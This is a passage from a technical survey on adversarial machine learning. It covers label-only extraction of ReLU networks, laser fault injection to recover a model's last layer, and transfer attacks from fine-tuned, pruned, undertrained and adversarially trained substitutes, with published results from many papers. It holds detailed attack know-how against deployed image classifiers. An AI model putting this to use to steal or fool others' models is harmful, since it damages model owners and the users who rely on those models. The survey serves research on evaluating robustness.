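Many services return only a label. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) notes that several authors had considered this a defence against functionally equivalent extraction, then challenges the idea. An attacker who sees only labels cannot measure the slope of a score but can still locate the decision boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between two inputs with different labels. In a ReLU network, the boundary consists of flat pieces and can bend where a neuron switches on or off, so the attacker can use these bends in place of the bends in the score.

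In 2025, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues published a label-only attack that they said ran in polynomial time. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) objects that their analysis assumes every neuron is on as often as it is off. A neuron that is always on never switches, so it produces no bend, and this can make the attack infeasible. The paper offers a workaround but describes both attacks as entirely theoretical, because they assume that the attacker can find the bends without numerical error.

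In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) extracted trained networks from their output labels alone, which they believe is a first for deep ReLU networks. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons and classified MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST clothing images. The attack took about 5.3 billion queries for four layers and 106 billion for six, nearly all of them to find bends in the decision boundary. Jagielski and colleagues needed about 150,000 queries for a shallower network of similar size, roughly 35,000 times fewer than the four-layer attack.

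After matching the neurons and scaling each weight vector to length 1, Ito and colleagues found that every recovered hidden-layer vector was within 0.00001 of the true one. The copies agreed with their targets on between 98.5% and 100% of 100,000 inputs made of Gaussian noise. Noise looks nothing like a digit, so these figures do not directly measure how well attacks on digits would transfer. Ito and colleagues also did not recover neurons that were active on at most 1% of the noise inputs, and some of those might be active on real images. The attack recovered every neuron in the network with 98.5% agreement, so the disagreement there is more likely due to numerical error than to missing neurons.

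Labels also leave one quantity undetermined that matters for an attack. Ito and colleagues note that multiplying all the scores by the same positive number λ changes no label. It does change the cross-entropy gradient, which is

∇L = λ Σ pₖ(∇zₖ − ∇z_y)

Here z is the list of scores before scaling, y is the true label, the sum runs over the wrong labels k, and pₖ is the probability of label k after scaling. Suppose the true label scores 3 and two wrong labels score 2 and 1. With λ = 1, the first wrong label is 2.7 times as probable as the second, so both influence the gradient. With λ = 5, it is 148 times as probable, so the second has almost no influence. A perfect label-only copy can therefore give different FGSM images from the target's. The attacker can avoid this by increasing the highest wrong score minus the true score, instead of the cross-entropy, because λ does not affect the direction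 of that difference's gradient.

Other papers improve parts of the label-only attack. *Normal Alignment* (2026) determines signs more accurately. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up the step that groups bends by neuron by several orders of magnitude. It tests the faster step on fully connected networks and on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) address the case where the attacker doesn't know the architecture.

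These methods still work only on small networks, and an attacker can fail even with extra access to the target. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, combined direct recovery with training on labels and gave some stages access to the target's gradients, hidden activations and true parameters. On two CIFAR-10 networks, the reconstructed models agreed with the targets on only 56.4% and 58.3% of inputs.

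### Networks that resist extraction

Some networks are impossible in practice to extract from their inputs and outputs alone, though measuring the hardware's power use can overcome this limit. Jagielski and colleagues construct networks of width 3k whose output is zero except on a tiny part of the input space. If each pixel can take p values, that part can be as small as 1/pᵏ of the whole, so finding it can take on the order of pᵏ queries. With 256 brightness levels and k = 10, that is about 10²⁴ queries. They also show that checking whether two networks compute the same function is NP-hard even with both sets of weights, which means no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

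The query bound hinders transfer attacks less than it seems to. An attacker who never finds the tiny region still has a copy that agrees with the target almost everywhere. If the test images lie in that region, an attacker who has similar images already knows where to query the target.

Training a copy of a deep network with random weights takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with depth if the method learns from averages over many examples, as gradient descent does. This limit doesn't apply to direct recovery because it examines individual bends. Trained networks don't have random weights, so the result doesn't show how well one can copy them.

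### The 93.4% figure

Foerster and colleagues cite 93.4% as the maximum fidelity that a trained copy reached when the attacker knew the target's training data and hyperparameters. The figure comes from an experiment by Jagielski and colleagues on Fashion-MNIST, which tested whether chance in training limits how closely a copy can match its target. They trained copies on the target's answers, either with the same initial weights and order of training examples as the target or with different ones, ten times for each setting. They then measured agreement on three kinds of input:

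| Inputs | Same initial weights and order | Both different |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| FGSM images made with the target | 73.6% | 67.1% |
| Uniform random noise | 65.7% | 60.2% |

So 93.4% is not an upper limit on fidelity, even in this experiment. Copies with the same initial weights and training order reached 93.7%, and only small irregularities in the graphics processor's arithmetic kept them from being identical. In the same paper, copies trained with 4,000 queries and additional unlabelled images reached 97.6% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. A preliminary test on Fashion-MNIST itself raised fidelity from 95% to 96.5% by also matching the target's gradients, which an ordinary attacker cannot query. The experiment that gave 93.4% still shows that chance alone can keep a trained copy well short of functional equivalence.

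The FGSM row matters more for transfer. Agreement fell to about two thirds on attacked images, although ε was only 25/255, so high fidelity on clean images is weak evidence of fidelity on nearby ones. The attacked images were computed on the target rather than on the copies, so the row isn't a transfer rate. It also counts two different wrong labels as disagreement, although an untargeted attack would have succeeded on both models.

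### Targets with one secret layer

Developers often start from a public model and retrain only part of it. In the simplest case, they retrain only the last layer, so an attacker who downloads the public model has the exact weights of every other layer. *SNIFF* (Breier, Jap and colleagues, 2020) shows how an attacker with physical access to the device running the model could recover the last layer as well.

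The attacker uses a laser or similar equipment to flip the sign of a single number during the calculation. Suppose an input of 0.5 to the last layer meets a secret weight of 0.8. Their product is 0.4, so flipping its sign lowers the label's score by 0.8. The attacker sees a drop of 0.8 in the logarithm of the ratio of that label's probability to another label's. The attacker knows the input, because the public layers produced it, and divides the drop by twice the input to get the weight, 0.8. In Breier and colleagues' software experiments, the error was below 10⁻¹³. The attacker then has the target's actual parameters, not just an equivalent set, so the attack is effectively white-box.

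### Fine-tuned models and their relatives

If the developer retrains every layer, the attacker has a relative of the target but not its weights. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of training a pair of models, one for the attacker and one as the target:

- Both models start from random weights and train separately.
- The target starts from the attacker's model, and the developer fine-tunes it on new data.
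- Both models start from a third model and train separately on different data.

Zhang and colleagues used a five-layer network for digits. The attacker ran FGSM on one model and applied the resulting images to the other without any queries. The paper reports accuracies equal to 1 − ASR, which is close to R. Pixels were scaled to between −1 and 1, so an ε of 0.125 is about 0.06 on the usual scale of 0 to 1.

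Fine-tuning made targets more resistant to white-box attacks. At ε = 0.125, an MNIST classifier trained from scratch had an adversarial accuracy of 50.86%, and one fine-tuned from an SVHN model had 84.96%. But fine-tuning made targets less resistant to black-box attacks when the attacker's model was related to the target. In these tests, the attacker held an MNIST model and the target classified USPS, another set of handwritten digits. At the same ε, the target's accuracy was above 80% when the models were unrelated, 70.59% when both descended from an SVHN model, and 17.53% when the target descended from the attacker's model. In the last case, adversarial images made with the attacker's model lowered the target's accuracy more than white-box FGSM did, so γ was negative.

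The parent was thus a far better substitute than an unrelated network. But γ can also fall after fine-tuning because the white-box attack is weaker, so a fall alone does not measure how good the substitute is. The USPS example is also extreme, because the developer fine-tuned on only 74 images, which probably left much of the MNIST model intact.

Attacks don't always transfer well between models fine-tuned from the same parent. When an SVHN model and a model for synthetic digits both started from an MNIST model, γ was higher than for unrelated networks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because MNIST differs too much from the other two datasets. The SVHN model was also trained on 604,000 images, which may have changed much of what it kept from the MNIST model. Measuring the distance between the weights, or the angle between the gradients, would help decide between these explanations,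 but the study measured only the length of the gradients. Fine-tuned models tended to have shorter gradients than models trained from scratch. This may explain their resistance to white-box FGSM, but it doesn't show how closely their gradients align with the parent's.

*Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) tests the question on a much larger scale. It starts with public image models trained without labels, known as backbones, and makes many classifiers from each by varying how they are tuned. It then tests attacks computed on one classifier against others from the same backbone, in about 20,000 pairings. These attacks outperformed strong query-based attacks and came close to white-box strength. So did an attack that used only the backbone, applying PGD to change the internal features it computes. An attacker may therefore need to know only which backbone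 the target was built from.

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) also finds a strong effect of shared pretraining. It concludes that transfer depends more on the pairing of substitute and target than on either the attack or the target alone. A target that withstands attacks from one substitute may therefore be badly matched with it rather than robust.

Experiments on fine-tuned speech recognisers show that a base model's gradients differ from those of the model fine-tuned from it. *TransferBreaker* (2026) compares defences by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing or added words as a percentage of those spoken. Training the recogniser on perturbations computed on its base model protected it less well against white-box attacks than training it on perturbations computed on the recogniser itself. If the two models had the same gradients, the two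 kinds of training would have been equivalent.

### Compressed and federated copies

Developers often compress a model before deploying it. Quantisation rounds its weights to a small set of values, and pruning sets many of them to zero. A calculation for a linear classifier gives some idea of the effect on FGSM. Suppose the classifier's weights are evenly spread between −1 and 1, and the developer prunes the half closest to zero. The cosine between the original and pruned weights is then 0.94.

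If the attacker holds the original and attacks the pruned copy, FGSM is as strong as a white-box attack, because every remaining weight has kept its sign and the pixels with pruned weights have no effect on the target. If the attacker holds the pruned copy and attacks the original, FGSM leaves half the pixels unchanged and raises the loss by only 75% as much as a white-box attack. The attack's strength therefore depends on the direction, even though the parameter distance is the same. Rounding has a similar effect, because it changes a weight's sign only when it rounds the weight to zero.

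In a deep network, small changes in the weights can switch neurons on or off and reverse the gradient at some pixels. Developers may also retrain a model after compressing it, which makes it more like a fine-tuned copy. If they round the neurons' outputs as well as the weights, the exact gradient is zero almost everywhere, as in Li and Merkel's binary networks, and even a white-box attacker has to approximate it. The uncompressed original may be a good source for that approximation.

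In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data, and a server combines their updates. A participant who receives the current shared weights can mount a white-box attack on that model. If another participant has fine-tuned the model on local data, the attacker has the original weights but not those of the fine-tuned target.

### The same weights on different hardware

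Even exact weights may not be enough if the target's hardware computes with them inexactly. Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, studied networks on analogue crossbars of the kind that Merkel used. In an ideal crossbar, the current in column j is

Iⱼ = Σ VᵢGᵢⱼ

where V is the input voltage and G is the conductance that stores the weight. In a real crossbar, current also meets resistance in the wires and at the edges of the grid, and the conductance itself shifts with the voltage. The output current then depends on all of these, and no simple formula describes it.

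Roy and colleagues simulated three crossbars and ran the same CIFAR-10 network on each. A non-ideality factor measures the average relative error in a crossbar's output. They attacked the network with 30 steps of PGD at ε = 1/255. In one version, the attacker had the exact weights but calculated the gradients as if the hardware were accurate. In the other, the attacker used a model of the crossbar with the largest errors, which was correct for only one of the three targets. Dividing their accuracies under attack by the clean accuracies gives these values of R:

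| Target's non-ideality factor | Clean accuracy | R, attacker ignores the hardware | R, attacker assumes a factor of 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 90.35% | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| 0.14 | 90.42% | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 0.26 | 88.34% | 0.62 | 0.33 |

On accurate digital hardware, R was 0.21. The crossbar with the smallest errors gave almost the same result when the attacker ignored the hardware. Its accuracy was 17.56% under that attack, against 43.45% when the attacker modelled the wrong crossbar. (The text of Roy and colleagues gives the first figure as 0.60%, but their own table shows that this belongs to ImageNet.)

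They conclude that a wrong hardware model is worse than none in this case. They also say that a mismatched model generally gives a weaker attack than ignoring the hardware, but in the middle row the wrong model helped the attacker. In each row, the stronger attack is the one whose assumed error is closer to the target's. For the first target, assuming no error is off by 0.07 and assuming 0.26 is off by 0.19. For the second, the two assumptions are off by 0.14 and 0.12.

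The gradients differ because the function depends on the hardware's resistances as well as the stored weights. Suppose a pixel affects the loss through two columns, which contribute +1.0 and −0.9 to an ideal gradient of +0.1. If resistance reduces the first contribution by 15% and the second by 3%, the gradient becomes 0.85 − 0.873 = −0.023. The stored weights are identical, but an attacker who ignores the hardware moves that pixel the wrong way. In a deep network, each layer also passes its errors on to the next. If the resistances are counted as parameters, equal parameters still give equal gradients, but copying the weight file doesn't give the attacker all the parameters.

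Even with the correct crossbar model, the attack was weaker than on digital hardware. One reason may be that the crossbar computes only the forward pass. Roy and colleagues recorded the activations from the simulated crossbar but calculated the derivatives as if its multiplications were exact, so their strongest white-box attack used approximate gradients.

They also tested attackers who did not have the weights and trained three substitute models on the target's outputs. At ε = 4/255, the crossbar with the largest errors had 30.35% accuracy against substitutes trained on outputs from digital hardware, and 1.27% against substitutes trained on its own outputs. Learning from the function that the hardware computes seems to have helped the attack a great deal, but it can't be the whole explanation. Substitutes trained on digital outputs and used against a digital target had the same advantage,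 and that target's accuracy was still 18.91%.

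## Tests with independently trained substitutes

An attacker who has no related model and can't query the target can still collect similar data and train a substitute from scratch. The substitute starts from different random weights and often has a different architecture, so the distance between its weights and the target's means little or is undefined. In experiments with such substitutes, black-box attacks have achieved from about 1% to at least 90% of the white-box success rate.

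### Digits and malware

Demontis and colleagues tested their theory that a black-box attack raises the target's loss by the white-box increase times the cosine between the substitute's and target's gradients. They trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using 5,900 MNIST images for each target and a different 5,900 for each substitute. They trained the substitutes on the true labels rather than the target's outputs. In each of ten random splits of the data, they attacked 1,000 test images with ℓ2 budgets up to 5. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, a budget of 1 changes each pixel by 0.036 and a budget of 5 by 0.18.

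The tests used six kinds of classifier: logistic regression, ridge regression, two kinds of support vector machine, a small neural network and a random forest. Each had a more and a less regularised version. Many pairs of these classifiers have no corresponding parameters. For example, a logistic regression has one weight for each pixel, while a random forest combines the votes of decision trees whose parameters are thresholds.

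For the models with gradients, Demontis and colleagues measured alignment on clean images. They also divided the target's error under the black-box attack by its error under the white-box attack, at a budget of 1, a ratio that Wang and colleagues later called nTASR. The correlation between alignment and this ratio was statistically significant. Better-aligned pairs also produced more similar perturbations for the same image.

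This supports gradient alignment as the cause, but it doesn't fully separate alignment from closeness of parameters. With the loss used in these tests, the gradient of a linear classifier is its weight vector, up to a sign. The alignment of two linear classifiers is therefore the cosine between their weight vectors, which also measures how close their parameters are, so only pairs that include a nonlinear model can separate the two explanations.

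More regularised substitutes transferred better on average, as the theory predicted. For each of the five kinds of classifier with gradients, a two-sided binomial test over the ten repetitions gave a p-value below 0.01. The more regularised version must therefore have transferred better in all ten repetitions, because nine out of ten would give a p-value of 0.02. These substitutes worked nearly as well when trained on only a fifth of the data (1,180 images).

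Random forests have no gradients, so a gradient attack can't target them directly. Attacks computed on other models still transferred to them, even when the perturbations were small. One tree classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

Demontis and colleagues repeated the experiment on Drebin, a collection of Android apps, some of which are malware. They described each app by 5,000 yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests. The attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app but not remove any, since removing one might break the app. The main findings held, and attacks built on the more regularised substitutes worked better in at least nine of the ten repetitions for every kind of classifier with gradients. Random forests were much harder to fool than they had been on digits, because changing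 so few features rarely affects enough of the trees.

### White-box and transfer attacks on ImageNet models

In their RobustBlack benchmark, Djilani and colleagues compared 13 black-box attacks with AutoAttack, a strong white-box attack, on ImageNet classifiers. (The abstract mentions eight defences, but the experiments cover nine defended models.) AutoAttack is a standard combination of several attacks that needs no tuning. Nine of the black-box attacks used only transfer from substitutes, two used only queries to the target, and two used both. The tests used 5,000 images and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

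The first target was an ordinary ResNet-50, and the substitute for most attacks was an ordinary WideResNet-50-2, a wider network of the same family. Neither was trained to resemble the other. The strongest pure transfer attack, LGV, trains the substitute further at a high learning rate and attacks the intermediate versions of the network. It changed the target's label on 90.11% of the images. A white-box attack can succeed on at most 100% of the images, so LGV's success rate was at least 90% of the white-box rate.

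The next target was an adversarially trained ResNet-50. LGV's success rate fell to 2.92%, while AutoAttack still reached 43.84%. Taking 1 − ASR as a rough estimate of R gives 0.97 for the black-box attack and 0.56 for the white-box attack. On the seven adversarially trained models with tabulated results, the best pure transfer attack's success rate was only 3% to 7% of AutoAttack's.

AutoAttack has an advantage in this comparison because it keeps the best result of several attacks on each image, but that can hardly explain a more than tenfold difference. The transfer attacks had not stopped too early either. In a test apparently at 16/255, running LGV for five times as many steps raised its success rate on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 only from 15.16% to 16.39%.

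The two ResNet-50 targets have the same architecture, and the substitute's weights had no special relation to either, so parameter distance is unlikely to explain the drop, and training is a better explanation. Results for one of the defended models also suggest that training matters. This model combines an ordinary classifier with an adversarially trained one, and AutoAttack had its lowest success rate against it, 25.48%. Yet transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled the other top models. Djilani and colleagues suggest that its ordinary classifier resembled the attackers' substitutes.

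### Ordinary and adversarially trained substitutes

If similar training is what matters, an adversarially trained substitute should work better against an adversarially trained target. Djilani and colleagues tested this with an ordinary and an adversarially trained WideResNet-101-2. Their most robust target was Swin-L, a large transformer. GHOST, an attack that varies the substitute's skip connections, fooled Swin-L 0.53% of the time with the ordinary substitute and 8.16% with the adversarially trained one. AutoAttack, a white-box attack, succeeded 25.98% of the time, so GHOST's success rate rose from 2% to 31% of the white-box rate.

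One version of the substitute transferred 15 times as well as the other, although neither version's parameters can be compared with a Swin-L's. Gradient alignment may explain the difference. On 1,000 images, the gradients of adversarially trained targets aligned better with those of adversarially trained substitutes than with those of ordinary ones, even across very different architectures. But against an ordinary ResNet-50, the adversarially trained substitutes did worse than the ordinary ones by an average of 35.19 percentage points.

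Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with plain PGD at 4/255. Every model classified all the clean test images correctly, so R is 1 − ASR. The last two columns below are arithmetic from their success rates:

| Substitute | Target | R, white-box | R, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
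| Adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Adversarially trained Swin-B | Adversarially trained ViT-B | 0.58 | 0.86 |

Almost no attacks transfer in the first two rows, where the classifiers have the same architecture but different training. The attacks do better in the last two rows, where only the architectures differ, but they are still much weaker than the white-box attacks. Across all twelve pairs of different adversarially trained classifiers, transfer success averaged 5.8%, compared with 30.2% for the white-box attacks.

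The transfer attack had only about a fifth of the white-box success rate against these classifiers, so the study's title overstates the result when it says that one breach exposes the whole family of defences. Wang and colleagues also tested OPS, the attack designed for transfer. It transferred equally well (5.9%), but its white-box average was only 10.9%, so its normalised transfer rate looks far better (0.54 instead of 0.19). Most of that difference comes from dividing by OPS's own low white-box average. A fair comparison divides by the strongest white-box result available, which gives about 0.20 for OPS.

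To look for a common cause, Wang and colleagues marked each pixel as +1 or −1 according to the sign of its gradient, or 0 if the gradient was negligible, and compared these maps between models. The average cosine was close to zero for pairs with at least one ordinary classifier and positive for every pair of adversarially trained classifiers. Since PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, this is close to the alignment the attack depends on.

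### A larger budget and a conflicting result

Awad and colleagues adversarially trained 36 ImageNet architectures. For their transfer tests they chose four small substitutes and eight large targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. Their attack, momentum integrated gradients (MIG), adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. It had a budget of 16/255 and 2,000 images. Dividing the average accuracy under attack by the average clean accuracy (64.3% for adversarially trained targets and 78.3% for ordinary ones) gives these values of R:

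| Substitute | Adversarially trained target | Ordinary target |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary | 0.75 | 0.42 |

The results in the first column match those of the other two studies. In the second column, the adversarially trained substitutes were also better against ordinary targets, whereas Djilani and colleagues had found them much worse.

The perturbation budget probably accounts for part of the disagreement. In Wang and colleagues' tests, PGD computed on an adversarially trained Swin-B fooled ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time at 16/255. At 4/255, PGD computed on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary one only 5.6% of the time. The two tests used different substitutes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

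The strength of the adversarial training may also matter. Awad and colleagues trained with perturbations of only 2/255. By Zhang, Hu and colleagues' explanation of why a little robustness helps transfer and a lot hurts it, substitutes trained with small perturbations should do well against ordinary targets. A test that varied the training budget and the attack budget separately could distinguish between the two explanations.

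Awad and colleagues attribute their result to the features the models use. In their attribution maps, an adversarially trained DenseNet relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while an ordinary one relied on the texture of its feathers. They argue that different models share features such as body parts more often than textures, so attacks on those features transfer. The few maps they show illustrate this explanation but don't test it.

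Substitutes with an architecture similar to the target's gave stronger attacks when the two models were also trained the same way. Attacks made on a normally trained DenseNet-121 lowered the R of a normally trained DenseNet-201 to 0.11, while those made on a normally trained small transformer lowered it only to 0.46. When the DenseNet-201 was adversarially trained, attacks from the normally trained DenseNet-121 lowered its R only to 0.73, but attacks from an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 lowered it to 0.11.

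The white-box tests in this study stop at 5/255, so the white-box and black-box attacks can't be compared at the same budget. Averaged over the eight adversarially trained targets, 20 steps of white-box PGD at 5/255 gave an R of 0.15. The black-box attacks from adversarially trained substitutes reached only 0.20 with more than three times that budget. Part of the difference comes from the method, since white-box MIG at 5/255 gave 0.32. The two sets of tests also used different images.

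### Systems that share a component

A purifier is a defence that tries to remove a perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. Wang and colleagues attacked eight of them, ranging from blurring and JPEG compression to diffusion models, which add noise to an image and then reconstruct it. They ran PGD through a fast diffusion purifier and tested the resulting images on the others. At 4/255 the average success rate was 80.4%, or 79.5% excluding a target with no purifier.

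This rate is far higher than any between adversarially trained classifiers, but the substitute and the target were not independent. Every system used the same ordinary ResNet-50 behind its purifier, so the attacker had the exact weights of the target's classifier and lacked only the purifier. Wang and colleagues chose this design to isolate the purifiers' effect. They argue that sharing a classifier doesn't make transfer inevitable, because attacks computed through a simple averaging filter succeeded only 7.4% of the time against DiffPure, a diffusion purifier. That result shows that a shared classifier isn't sufficient for high transfer, but the more successful attack might still have done much worse against a separately trained classifier.

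Both attacks have results for the two blurring filters. With the averaging filter, the system classified 87.0% of the clean images correctly. The transferred attack reduced this to 5.8%, for an R of 0.07, and the white-box attack reduced it to 0%. With the Gaussian filter, R was 0.04 under the transferred attack and 0 under the white-box attack. For the five diffusion purifiers, the black-box R ranged from 0.09 to 0.44, but no matching white-box values are available, because computing gradients through most of them takes a great deal of memory.

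Another test used systems that answer questions about pictures. The systems shared a language model but had different image encoders. When the attacker's system used FARE and the target's used SimCLIP, the attack succeeded on 11.6% of 500 images, compared with 12.8% for the white-box attack. R was 0.88 and 0.87 respectively, a difference of six images.

This near-equality doesn't come from independent training either, because FARE and SimCLIP are both adversarially fine-tuned versions of the same public encoder, CLIP. Attacks computed on CLIP fooled the CLIP system 35% of the time but never fooled FARE or SimCLIP. So a parent model can be a useless substitute if fine-tuning has changed how the model responds to perturbations, but two models fine-tuned from it for the same purpose can still be good substitutes for each other.

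### Undertrained substitutes

In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) found that partly trained networks made much better substitutes than fully trained ones. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, saved a copy after each epoch (one pass through the training images) and used the copies to attack separately trained targets. The copies they counted as fully trained had the lowest loss on held-out images and came from epochs 80 to 89.

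With a budget of 0.05, iterative FGSM reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 22.40% using a fully trained ResNet-18 substitute, and to 2.20% using the best checkpoint from earlier in the substitute's training. With momentum, the attack reduced accuracy to 15.63% and 2.23%. Miller and Vosoughi describe the 2.23% result as a 97.65% reduction, which implies a clean accuracy of about 95%. R for the momentum attack was therefore about 0.16 with the fully trained substitute and 0.02 with the undertrained one. On GoogLeNet, a different architecture, R fell from 0.28 to 0.06.

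The substitute's training epoch mattered more than the choice of attack. With a fully trained substitute, ILA, a more sophisticated method that refines an existing perturbation inside the substitute's layers, reduced the ResNet-18 target's accuracy to 9.98% at best. The simple iterative attack reduced it further with an undertrained substitute.

A half-trained network is less accurate than the target and at a different stage of training, so closeness in either respect can't explain why it works as a substitute. Miller and Vosoughi tested the effect of stage directly by attacking the target at many points in its training. Substitutes from epochs 20 to 40 worked best against almost all of these versions, including those trained for far longer. If matching the stage helped, the best substitute epoch would have changed with the target's epoch.

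The result is consistent with the view that aligned gradients help. Miller and Vosoughi attribute the improvement partly to gradients that are more universal across models and partly to lower curvature, which leaves fewer local peaks in the loss where an attack can get stuck. Their results with momentum, which is supposed to carry an attack past such peaks, fit the second explanation. Momentum lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy from 35.42% to 26.64% when the substitute was fully trained, but made almost no difference when it was undertrained (5.61% and 5.62%). One would expect this if peaks were no longer in the way, although an attack that already succeeds so often also has less room to improve.

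Some of the advantage comes from selection, since the undertrained figures use the best epoch, chosen after the results were known. This bias is probably modest, because for nearly all the attacks the same epoch was best against every target, so an attacker could find it by testing on other models. The gains were also less reliable on ImageNet. An undertrained DenseNet-121 reduced a ResNet-18 to 5.31% instead of 17.08%, but an undertrained MobileNetV2 was slightly worse than the fully trained version against three of the five targets.

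### Closed models

All the comparisons with a white-box attack require the target's weights. An outsider who tests a closed commercial model can submit attacked images and measure the black-box R, but has no white-box curve for comparison. Without the weights, the outsider also cannot compute measures such as nTASR or, as Demontis and colleagues acknowledge, gradient alignment.

A weak transfer attack is hard to interpret. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, PGD from an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 6.8% of the time, and PGD from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 5.6% of the time. To an evaluator without the weights, the two targets would look about equally robust, but white-box PGD succeeded on 32.2% of images against the adversarially trained target and on all of them against the ordinary one.

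The outsider can bound the gap more tightly when the transfer attack is strong. A black-box R of 0.02 means the gap is at most 0.02, while a black-box R of 0.90 means it could be anything up to 0.90.

The outsider could also train a stand-in for the closed model and measure the gap on that. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the outsider guesses the way the developer trained the real model. LGV's success rates were 90.11% and 2.92% against Djilani and colleagues' two ResNet-50s, which had the same architecture but were trained differently.

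## Black-box attacks that match or beat the white-box attack

Comparing white-box and black-box attacks can mislead even when a researcher has the target's weights, because the black-box attack sometimes looks stronger. Zhang and colleagues' USPS classifier, for example, lost more accuracy to adversarial images made with its parent model than to white-box FGSM. Knowing less about a target can't help an attacker, so the white-box attack in such a case must have used the weights poorly.

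### Why the best white-box attack can't lose

An attacker who holds the target's weights can run a private copy of it, query that copy without limit, train a substitute on its answers and download the same public models as any outsider. The white-box attacker can therefore find any image that a black-box attacker can find. For a given budget ε and a given amount of computing,

best white-box R ≤ best black-box R

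This ordering applies only to the best attack of each kind. If a measured black-box R is lower than the white-box R by more than sampling error, the white-box attack was weaker than it could have been. The black-box R is then an upper limit on R under the best white-box attack.

An attacker with the weights could also run both attacks and keep whichever works on each image, so computing R from the worst result for each image gives a tighter limit.

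Equal values need the same caution. They may mean that the black-box attack is very strong, or that the white-box attack is weak.

### Gradient masking

FGSM and PGD work only if the target's gradient points towards a higher loss. Under gradient masking, the gradient is uninformative even though adversarial images exist within the perturbation budget. A transfer attack uses another model's gradient, so masking in the target doesn't hinder it.

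Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, ICLR 2018, and found that seven relied on masking. They broke six completely and one partially. They distinguish three causes:

- **Shattered gradients** come from operations without a useful derivative, such as rounding.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from randomness in the defence. One defence randomly resized and padded each image, and its designers' strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random versions of the image and reduced this to 0%.
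- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long chains of computation. PixelDefend, a purifier of this kind, claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With an approximate gradient, the attack left 9%.

Thermometer encoding, one of the defences with shattered gradients, is an example of how masking can make a black-box attack stronger than a white-box one. It replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of digits, one per level. Each digit is 1 if the brightness exceeds that level and 0 otherwise, so with ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in brightness usually doesn't change the row, so the gradient is zero.

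The designers combined this encoding with adversarial training and tested it with their own iterative white-box attack, which left 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. A black-box attack using adversarial images from an ordinary adversarially trained model left only 67%. Athalye and colleagues then reduced accuracy to 30% with a white-box attack called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the network unchanged to get its output but replaces each jump with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. This raised γ from −0.16, meaning the black-box attack was slightly stronger than the white-box attack, to 1.23, meaning it was much weaker, although only the white-box attack had changed.

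### When one gradient step is a poor guide

A network can also mask its gradient without any unusual component. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, studied an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet images that a one-step attack had altered. The attack was a relative of FGSM that moves the image towards the label the network considers least likely. With ε = 16/256, they found these error rates:

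| Attack on the adversarially trained network | Error | R |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 1.00 |
| White-box, one step | 26.6% | 0.94 |
| Strongest transfer attack | 40.8% | 0.76 |
| White-box, random move and then one step | 64.8% | 0.45 |

The transfer figure is the highest from 20 combinations of method and substitute, which favors the black-box attacker. But the black-box attack was also stronger when both attacks used the same method. One-step images made on an Inception v4 network caused 36.3% error, for an R of 0.82.

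In the last row, the attacker first moves every pixel by half the budget in a random direction, then computes the gradient and uses the other half. This works because the network's loss curves sharply close to the original image, so the gradient there is a poor guide to the loss further away. The gradient was large enough to use, with an average length of 0.17, compared with 0.10 in an ordinary Inception v3.

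Tramèr and colleagues trace the curvature to the training method. The network can lower its training loss either by learning to resist strong perturbations or by curving its loss surface so that the one-step attack produces weak ones. Adversarial images made on the adversarially trained network were also weak against other models. They caused 31.1% error on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for images made on an ordinary Inception v3. A network with masked gradients is therefore a poor substitute model for black-box attacks, and white-box attacks on it also give misleading results.

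To prevent this, they added adversarial images made on other, fixed models, whose attacks the network in training can't weaken. With three such models, the one-step white-box attack was again stronger than the strongest transfer attack, causing 43.3% error compared with 33.4%. With two, the transfer attack was still slightly stronger (34.0% compared with 30.0%). The change helped mainly against transfer attacks, and the white-box attack with a random move still caused about as much error as before.

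### Binary activations

Li and Merkel's digit classifiers have shattered gradients by design, because their hidden neurons output only 0 or 1 and the exact gradient is zero almost everywhere. For training, they replaced the missing slope with

σ(2s)(1 − σ(2s))

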